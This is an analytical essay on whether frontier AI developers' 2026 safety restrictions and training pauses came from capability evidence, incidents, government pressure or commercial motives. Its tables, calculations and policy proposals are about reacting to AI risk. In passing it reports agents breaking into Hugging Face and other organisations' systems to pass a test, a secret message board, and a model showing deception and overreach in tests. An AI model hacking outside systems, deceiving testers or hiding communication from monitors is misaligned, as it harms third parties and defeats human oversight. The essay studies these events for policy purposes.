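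Some developers did not announce their restrictions at once, as they would have if publicity were their main motive. Amodei disclosed only in late November that Anthropic had held back the public release of some new models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on that week's announcements. Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it did more testing and tightened its controls, and neither step earned it any praise at the time.

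A shortage of computing power could make a developer look cautious. If a model needs too much computing power to serve to everyone, the developer loses less by withholding it, and citing safety sounds better than admitting to a shortage. Some evidence suggests that computing power was tight. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let many subscribers spend only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after a week charged them separately for using it. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because of demand for Astra.

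Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that decision alongside Altman's suggestion to staff that OpenAI might coordinate a slowdown with its rivals. The coincidence is suspicious, but OpenAI was open about the shortage and gave separate reasons for its pauses. The shortage also doesn't explain the caution well. OpenAI's first pause in training ended before Astra's launch created the extra demand, and the new monitoring used computing power the company could have sold. The shortage may have made the second pause, which began nine days after Siddiqui's report, less painful.

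A chip shortage also doesn't explain the form of Anthropic's restrictions. A company that is only short of chips can raise its prices or limit everyone's use, as Anthropic later did with Fable 5. If chips were its only concern, Anthropic would have had no reason to give away up to $100 million in use of Mythos Preview, or to block questions about hacking while answering questions about other subjects.

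### Stock market plans

A company about to sell shares has new reasons to avoid a disaster, a lawsuit or a quarrel with the government. Bove argued that hostility from Washington could obstruct Anthropic's listing, and that investors would worry that the government could turn off the company's models at will. This may help explain why Anthropic offered so much cooperation in return for Fable 5.

Anthropic's stock market listing explains little of what the company did earlier. It strengthened its security for Claude Opus 4 a year before it filed for the listing, and it restricted Mythos Preview about two months before the filing. If pleasing Washington had been its priority in June, it would probably have withdrawn Fable 5 when officials asked.

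A listing also creates pressure in the other direction, because investors want growth. Anthropic's prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to a Reuters report that Basu cited. The warning is weak evidence that Anthropic fears its technology, since companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to guard against lawsuits.

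OpenAI, by contrast, delayed its listing. Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions." By that account, the delay was a sacrifice for safety, because public shareholders might have pressed the company to release models sooner. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that money would make waiting much less costly. The company was also under investigation for security failures, which gave it other reasons to avoid public scrutiny of its accounts.

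### Rules that could burden rivals

The most serious business explanation is that developers are voluntarily cautious partly to encourage laws that would protect their lead. Large companies can afford audits, safety teams and lawyers that small ones cannot, so they may gain from strict rules even though they have to obey them too.

Sacks made this charge in detail after Amodei proposed legislation in November. Amodei had written that the rules would fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. Sacks replied that template legislation Anthropic's lobbyists were circulating defined a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models now use. California and New York both set the threshold at 10^26. The proposed definition also counted later training, so a small company that adapted a freely available model might need embedded evaluators,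 independent audits and a safety framework of its own.

If Sacks described the draft correctly, this is a good objection to the threshold. But the threshold is easy to fix, since a revenue test like California's would spare most small companies.

Other parts of Amodei's proposal would mainly burden leaders like Anthropic. He wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. This would slow the company with the best model and give its rivals time to catch up. That month, OpenAI proposed a ceiling on AI's abilities that would rise as safety research advanced. The ceiling would also stop the leader first. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would prefer rules with high fixed costs and no limit on speed.

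But Anthropic's trial of the waiting period lasts only 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period it wants the law to impose. The facts don't show whether Anthropic is unable to slow down much alone or supports strong limits only when they also bind its competitors.

OpenAI also proposed federal rules in a June blueprint, which Khan (2026) described as a plan to write recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI argued that such choices should be made through democratic processes rather than by companies. A single federal standard would protect the public more evenly than differing state laws, and it would also be more convenient for OpenAI.

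Smaller developers had similar worries about the unpublished federal framework. Fortune reported in August that companies with open-weight models did not know whether they could submit them for review. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that the government had approved.

One of Anthropic's measures could have directly handicapped competitors. When it released Fable 5, it secretly limited how well the model could help with AI research. It dropped the policy by the next day, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The limit might slow the dangerous automation of AI research, but it would also slow any rival that used the model. A company acting only for safety could have told its customers about the limit.

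Regulatory advantage is a plausible motive for some of what Anthropic and OpenAI say about policy, but it is a less convincing explanation for actions that set a company back. Anthropic lost six weeks of training immediately, while a law might pass years later or never. The delay could still serve that motive, because a company that has made a sacrifice is more persuasive when it asks for a law, and Amodei presented his company's steps as a way of showing that it believed in the proposed rules.

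### Eleven cases compared

The table applies these explanations to eleven well-known cases in which a developer tightened its practices. An earlier incident counts only if the developer or reporters linked it to the decision, or if the developer's own agents had recently caused it.

| Case | Prior evidence of capability | Prior incident | Government action | Business advantage | Cost borne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
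| GPT-2, staged release (2019) | Fluent text; misuse mostly guessed | None | None | Publicity | Small, since OpenAI was not selling it |
| GPT-4, months of safety work (2022–23) | Broad gains in tests | None | None | A more reliable product | Later launch |
| Claude Opus 4, stronger protections (May 2025) | Possible help with weapons | None | None | Protection of company secrets | More than 100 security controls |
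| Mythos Preview, restricted release (April 2026) | Working attacks on real software | None | None known | Publicity; less strain on computing power | Lost sales; free use worth up to $100 million |
| Fable 5, launch safeguards (June 2026) | Same class as Mythos Preview | None | Voluntary testing | Permitted a public launch; hindered copying | Annoyed customers; data retention |
| GPT-5.6, limited preview (June 2026) | Large gains in hacking | None | White House request | Avoided a possible order | 13 days' delay |
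| Fable 5, extra classifier (June 2026) | A bypass that revealed no unique ability | Amazon's report | Export controls | Restored sales | More false alarms |
| OpenAI, first training pause (summer 2026) | Underestimated before the incident | Hugging Face break-in | None known | Less legal and reputational risk | Two weeks without its main training |
| GPT-6 Astra, slowdown (August 2026) | Possibly at the Critical threshold | Break-in by other models | None known | Less legal and reputational risk | Slower research; costly monitoring |
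| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved (September 2026) | Deception and overreach in tests | Several | White House meeting the next day | Avoided selling a faulty product | A planned flagship |
| Anthropic, delayed pretraining (November 2026) | Expected in the next generation | Intrusions by its agents that summer | Accord, but no order | Support for its legislative campaign | At least six weeks |

In the first five cases, the developer gave something up before any relevant incident and without being ordered or asked to restrict the model. These cases deserve the most weight, but some are stronger than others. OpenAI gave up little by being cautious with GPT-2, and much of its safety work on GPT-4 also made the model a better product. Fable 5's safeguards allowed Anthropic to sell a kind of model it had been withholding, and government testers had already helped examine the safeguards.

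That leaves two strong cases, Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview. In both, the developer found a danger in its own tests and accepted real costs, although nobody outside had forced it to. The size of those costs is uncertain. Anthropic has not said how much it could have earned from Mythos Preview, and $100 million in free use costs a company less than that, because the figure normally reflects what customers would have paid.

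Both cases also come from Anthropic. They show that evidence of a model's power can make a developer more careful, but not that it generally does. OpenAI slowed Astra on a suspicion about what the model could do, but it did so 18 days after discovering that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The slowdown isn't a clear third case, because nobody can say whether OpenAI would have been as careful without the break-in.

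Anthropic's training delay has a similar weakness. Amodei denied that an incident prompted it, and if he is right, the delay belongs with the two strong cases. But Anthropic's agents had broken into other organizations' systems a few months earlier. Those break-ins could have made the company more cautious even if they didn't prompt the delay.

The cause also seems to vary with the type of caution. Release restrictions mostly followed evidence of capability, at least until June 2026. OpenAI's long interruptions to training came after incidents. Governments caused short delays and some extra testing, and their laws mostly affected disclosure.

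The sample is small, and it is far from random because it leaves out launches at which developers tightened nothing. The count is also biased toward the caution hypothesis, because the US government hardly ever intervened in releases before 2026, so almost any early restriction came "before an order."

### Why dates cannot settle it

The dates rule out some explanations. The September accord came too late to have caused the August slowdown, and the Hugging Face break-in happened three months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, so it did not cause that restriction. Dates are much less useful for choosing among the remaining causes, because those causes affect one another.

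More capable models cause more serious incidents. OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face only because they were persistent and good at hacking. More capable models also lead governments to act. Mythos Preview led to the June executive order, and the program under that order was still being built when the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. On the day the Fable 5 controls ended, the director of the CIA compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Officials were reacting to AI's power, much as Sutskever had predicted governments would.

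Developers almost certainly would not have tightened their practices this much if their models had stayed as weak as those of 2023. But the caution hypothesis is about whether they would have done so merely because they saw how powerful the models were, with no accident or government pressure, and in many cases they probably would not have.

Incidents are also hard to separate from capability as a cause, because an incident can change what a developer believes about its model's capability. If the break-in taught OpenAI that it had underestimated the model that escaped, the company became more careful because it recognized the model's power, as the hypothesis says, but it learned of that power from an accident. According to Basu, The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside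 systems. If that report is right, warnings alone had not been enough, and OpenAI lacked a reason to take them seriously more than it lacked information.

A developer may restrict a model before any government order because it expects one, as OpenAI may have done in June. Anthropic could likewise have feared in April that a careless release of Mythos Preview would bring harsh regulation. In such cases, the government is part of the cause even though the developer acts first.

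Comparing companies helps a little in identifying the cause, because outside pressure alone cannot explain some of the differences between them. Meta and xAI faced the same California law, but their safety grades had moved in opposite directions by July. OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same federal government in April, but only Anthropic withheld a whole model.

Isolating the cause of a new restriction will be harder from now on, because every one will follow the incidents of summer 2026 and every American developer now knows that the government can take a model off the market within hours. A company's internal records would be better evidence than the dates of its decisions. GPT-5.6 is informative because Altman said publicly what OpenAI had planned before the government intervened. Embedded evaluators could look for similar evidence in other cases by comparing a company's release plans before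 and after a worrying test result, an accident or a call from the US government.

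## What the record implies for relying on reactive caution

Whatever made developers more careful, most of their caution came after they had seen a danger in a model or an incident. Relying on such reactive caution is reasonable only if five conditions hold:

1. Someone notices the danger before it causes a catastrophe.
2. The people in charge decide quickly what to do.
3. They can build good enough safeguards in the time they gain.
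4. Rivals do not cancel out the gain.
5. People can survive the first serious failure and learn from it.

### How the conditions have held up

Developers can easily be late to recognize a danger that grows gradually. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15, 2026 had crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic did not announce until November 10, 118 days later, that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The risk from the July models was low, so the delay probably did little harm, but a developer that recognizes a danger four months late has less time to prepare.

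OpenAI decided much faster about Astra, announcing restrictions on August 7, a day after it concluded that the model might have reached the Critical threshold. A company can move this quickly because few people have to agree. Governments are usually slower. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The US order against Claude Fable 5 was an exception. It came three days after the model's release, but before anyone had agreed on how to judge a jailbreak.

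Some safeguards take far longer to build than others. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run mainly to better secure its weights and improve the model's alignment, according to a passage from Amodei's essay in Landymore (2026), *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. A company can add monitors and restrict access in six weeks, but it cannot build defenses against the most capable states in that time. RAND thought some of those defenses would take years.

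Competition reduced what Anthropic gained by restricting Claude Mythos Preview. The public could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was still withholding its model. By Epoch AI's central estimates, GPT-5.5 was only about four months behind Mythos Preview in exploiting software flaws. Defenders still got a head start, but a smaller one than they would have had if OpenAI had also waited.

Amodei noted that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in and that the economic damage was minimal, and he urged every frontier developer to act as if the break-in had happened to it. If they do, the whole industry can learn from one company's accident. But the damage was small partly because the agents were not more capable, and OpenAI cannot count on that next time. Some failures, such as the theft of a model's weights, also cannot be undone.

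### How far AI advances while a developer reacts

Models keep improving while a developer reacts to a danger. METR tracks part of this improvement with its "time horizon," the length of task a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment and colleagues published the newest version of the time horizon chart on November 20, 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially in the update. The example below assumes the horizon doubles every 120 days.

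OpenAI's response to the break-in gives realistic figures for the delay:

- **Detecting:** about 55 days, from late May, when a team noticed some of the agents' activity, to July 20, when OpenAI discovered its role.
- **Deciding:** about a day.
- **Building safeguards:** 39 days, until OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28.

The total is about 95 days, in which the horizon of the best models would grow by a factor of 2^(95/120), or about 1.73. A safeguard that OpenAI designed for the models of late May would then have to contain models that could handle tasks 73% longer.

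A pause reduces this growth. The table shows how much the horizon would grow over the 95 days if all progress stopped for 11 days, the length of OpenAI's September pause, or for six weeks, the length of Anthropic's training delay. The last column assumes progress is twice as fast.

| Length of pause | Horizon doubles every 120 days | Horizon doubles every 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 times | 3.00 times |
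| 11 days | 1.62 times | 2.64 times |
| Six weeks | 1.36 times | 1.84 times |

An 11-day pause makes little difference at either speed. A six-week pause helps more, but if progress doubles in speed, growth would still be slightly faster than at the old speed with no pause. This is a realistic worry, given METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed.

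The table also overstates the effect of pauses, because real ones stop only part of a company's work. The forecaster Eli Lifland modeled Anthropic's delay for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continues. He thought the model slightly understated the effect.

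Faster detection would help more than either pause. If OpenAI had recognized the danger within a day in May, the response would have taken 41 days instead of 95, and the horizon would have grown by a factor of 1.27. That is less growth than a complete six-week halt would have allowed, and faster detection would have cost far less. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes in September, so the company has already made much of this improvement for the kinds of behavior its monitors can detect.

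Quick alerts and short pauses don't help much with safeguards that take years to build. If a defense takes two years to build and the horizon doubles every 120 days, the horizon grows about 68-fold in that time. If it doubles every 60 days, it grows about 4,600-fold. Nobody should take these figures literally, but they show why a developer has to start building the defense before it sees the danger. There may not be two years left, either. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

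The calculation depends more on how fast the horizon grows than on its exact length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that one kind of error in METR's data could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. If the doubling time changed by up to 10% in either direction, the horizon would grow to between 1.65 and 1.84 times its starting length over the 95 days.

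A more serious objection is that the horizon may exaggerate progress on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated. If the horizon on real work doubled only once a year, it would grow by about 20% in 95 days, and a developer would have far more time to react.

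The rate that applies probably depends on the danger. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models improve more slowly at work like this because software cannot easily check it. They may improve at hacking at closer to METR's rate, since software can check whether an attack succeeds.

### Why reacting can be reasonable

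Rules written early often target the wrong dangers. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce fake text. Its first safety framework featured persuasion prominently, but OpenAI dropped that category 16 months later. A company that had spent those years preparing only for propaganda would have been poorly prepared for agents that hack other companies to pass a test.

Early models are also poor subjects for research. Amodei wrote that studying the alignment of 2023's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, while today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight." On this view, a developer that waits can aim its safeguards at faults it has observed.

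This is a good argument for doing much of the alignment research late, but a weaker one for delaying security and monitoring. OpenAI did not need to foresee a secret message board to run its existing monitors or check that its test environment was isolated. Such precautions protect against many dangers, including some nobody has thought of.

Developers can also learn from experience without waiting for an accident. Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that the best hope of reducing risk fast enough may be to treat safety practices more like products, releasing early versions and improving them. The early versions will have faults, but a developer that has tried a safeguard on a harmless model will know more about how to use it on a dangerous one.

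### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 on the ideas behind safety frameworks, promoted if-then commitments as a compromise between acting early and waiting. A developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay development or release if they are not ready. The developer chooses the danger sign and the response in advance, but carries out the full response only if the danger appears.

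In a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Karnofsky used the term "tripwire" for a danger sign, such as a model that could guide a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He imagined someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model would cross the tripwire if its advice gave this person a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10%.

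The developer could then release the model only if determined users reliably failed to get such advice from it and terrorists were highly unlikely to be able to steal the weights. If the developer could not meet both conditions, it should not even store the model.

Nobody can safely test this tripwire directly, since that would mean helping people make real weapons. Researchers could instead give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, or compare a model's answers with a human expert's. Because these tests are imperfect, Karnofsky recommended requiring the safeguards when a model seems close to the tripwire.

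People who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on such a rule, because it requires safeguards soon if dangerous AI arrives soon, and little more than testing if it arrives late or never. Developers can also act faster because they have already decided what to do, and their security teams have a target to prepare for.

The record shows both benefits only in part. Anthropic had ASL-3 protections ready when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them. OpenAI had a written threshold for Astra but no matching standard for safeguards, so it had to work out much of its response after the model approached the threshold.

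If-then commitments do less to help people notice danger. Karnofsky acknowledged that developers will probably never be able to fully rule out a tripwire ability in a model, and that today's lists may omit the most important risks. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) suggested six abilities to prepare for, but a list can cover only dangers its author has imagined. He also thought that reacting might be a better way to handle harms that build up through many small incidents.

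Competition is the other weak point. Karnofsky suggested an escape clause that would let a company drop its commitments if a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. In 2024 he hoped this situation was not imminent. Less than 18 months later, Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause, citing the danger of letting careless developers set the pace.

Karnofsky warned that voluntary promises would not stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities." He thought governments might be able to turn proven commitments into law within about two years. By late 2026, California required large developers to follow their own frameworks but let them choose most of the capability thresholds that trigger safeguards.

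Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. By July 2025 he believed humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He still thought a frontier developer could reduce risk by trying out policies that regulators might later require.

### Proposals to replace goodwill

In 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed several measures that would depend less on each company's willingness to be careful. These would mainly help outsiders notice danger, give researchers more time, or restrain rivals, but none would make a catastrophic first failure much easier to survive.

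#### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators would make it harder for a developer to miss or hide a danger. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the outside evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without its editorial control. These terms are much better than those of METR's autumn assessment, which Anthropic heavily redacted.

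Amodei's reason for admitting them was that Anthropic still chooses "what to include and omit" in its own reports. Brittney Ball quoted this concession approvingly in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), but complained that he never said to whom he would explain those models.

Evaluators also can warn of a danger but cannot make a developer respond. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank's regulator can order it to change. His proposed law would partly address this by letting the government block training, internal use or release through a defined procedure. Lifland supported both ideas, though he expected officials to face many disputed judgment calls because the science of measuring AI risk is still immature.

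Evaluators also help less if a company's standards are too low. Mowshowitz considers even the best practices at Anthropic "woefully inadequate." If he is right, proof that Anthropic follows them would be only slightly reassuring.

#### A waiting period of 60 to 90 days

Amodei also wants developers to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. This would give researchers time to notice the new model's faults and build safeguards. Anthropic's own 14-day trial is a smaller version of this.

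Critics mostly object that the wait is too short. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers continue working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in September for an extra year or two, but by this estimate his proposal would add about four months.

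Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock's similar estimate also relies on the AI Futures Project's model, so it does not independently confirm his. Lifland assumed that the rule would cover every small improvement to a model. If it covered only large jumps, as Amodei's wording suggests, a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

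Lifland still called the idea promising and wanted a longer wait. He preferred to limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research, which would also slow work with older models. But he thought reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

#### OpenAI's shared limits

OpenAI's proposal would mainly address pressure from rivals. On November 30 Altman and Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Under OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. A careful company would then have less reason to fear that a careless one would overtake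 it. OpenAI said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost."

OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of eight means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. Companies could compare their models this way if they used the same text and counted it in the same units.

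However, perplexity is a poor measure of danger because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. A limit based on a general score could therefore miss a jump in hacking ability like Mythos Preview's.

OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible place to start, but it may already be hard to enforce, since GPT-6 Astra can apparently solve difficult math problems without writing out its reasoning. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen if a company broke it. The proposal does not restrain any developer until someone settles these questions.

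#### Pausing only if rivals pause

A company can avoid falling behind by promising to slow down only if its rivals do. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. Scientific American reported that the company thought a pause could hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show they had slowed. Anthropic pointed to treaties on nuclear missiles as a loose model.

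Conditional promises to pause solve the problem of rivals only if someone starts the process. If each of three companies promises to pause once the other two have paused, all three can keep their promises without ever pausing. They would have to agree on when to pause, what work must stop, and who checks.

Critics also doubt that Anthropic means it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead." The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) noted that a pause would be convenient for a company already earning billions of dollars, since its revenue would continue while its competitors stood still. Anthropic later began a training delay without waiting for others, which is some evidence against Giansiracusa's view.

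An agreement that covered only American companies would leave out China. Amodei welcomed US plans for a hotline with China to report AI incidents. The hotline could help each country learn from the other's accidents, but it would not slow either down.

Lifland wants to reverse the order of a conditional pause by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without letting China take the lead. This plan does not require anyone else to move first, but the United States would give up part of its lead before knowing whether China would agree to anything.
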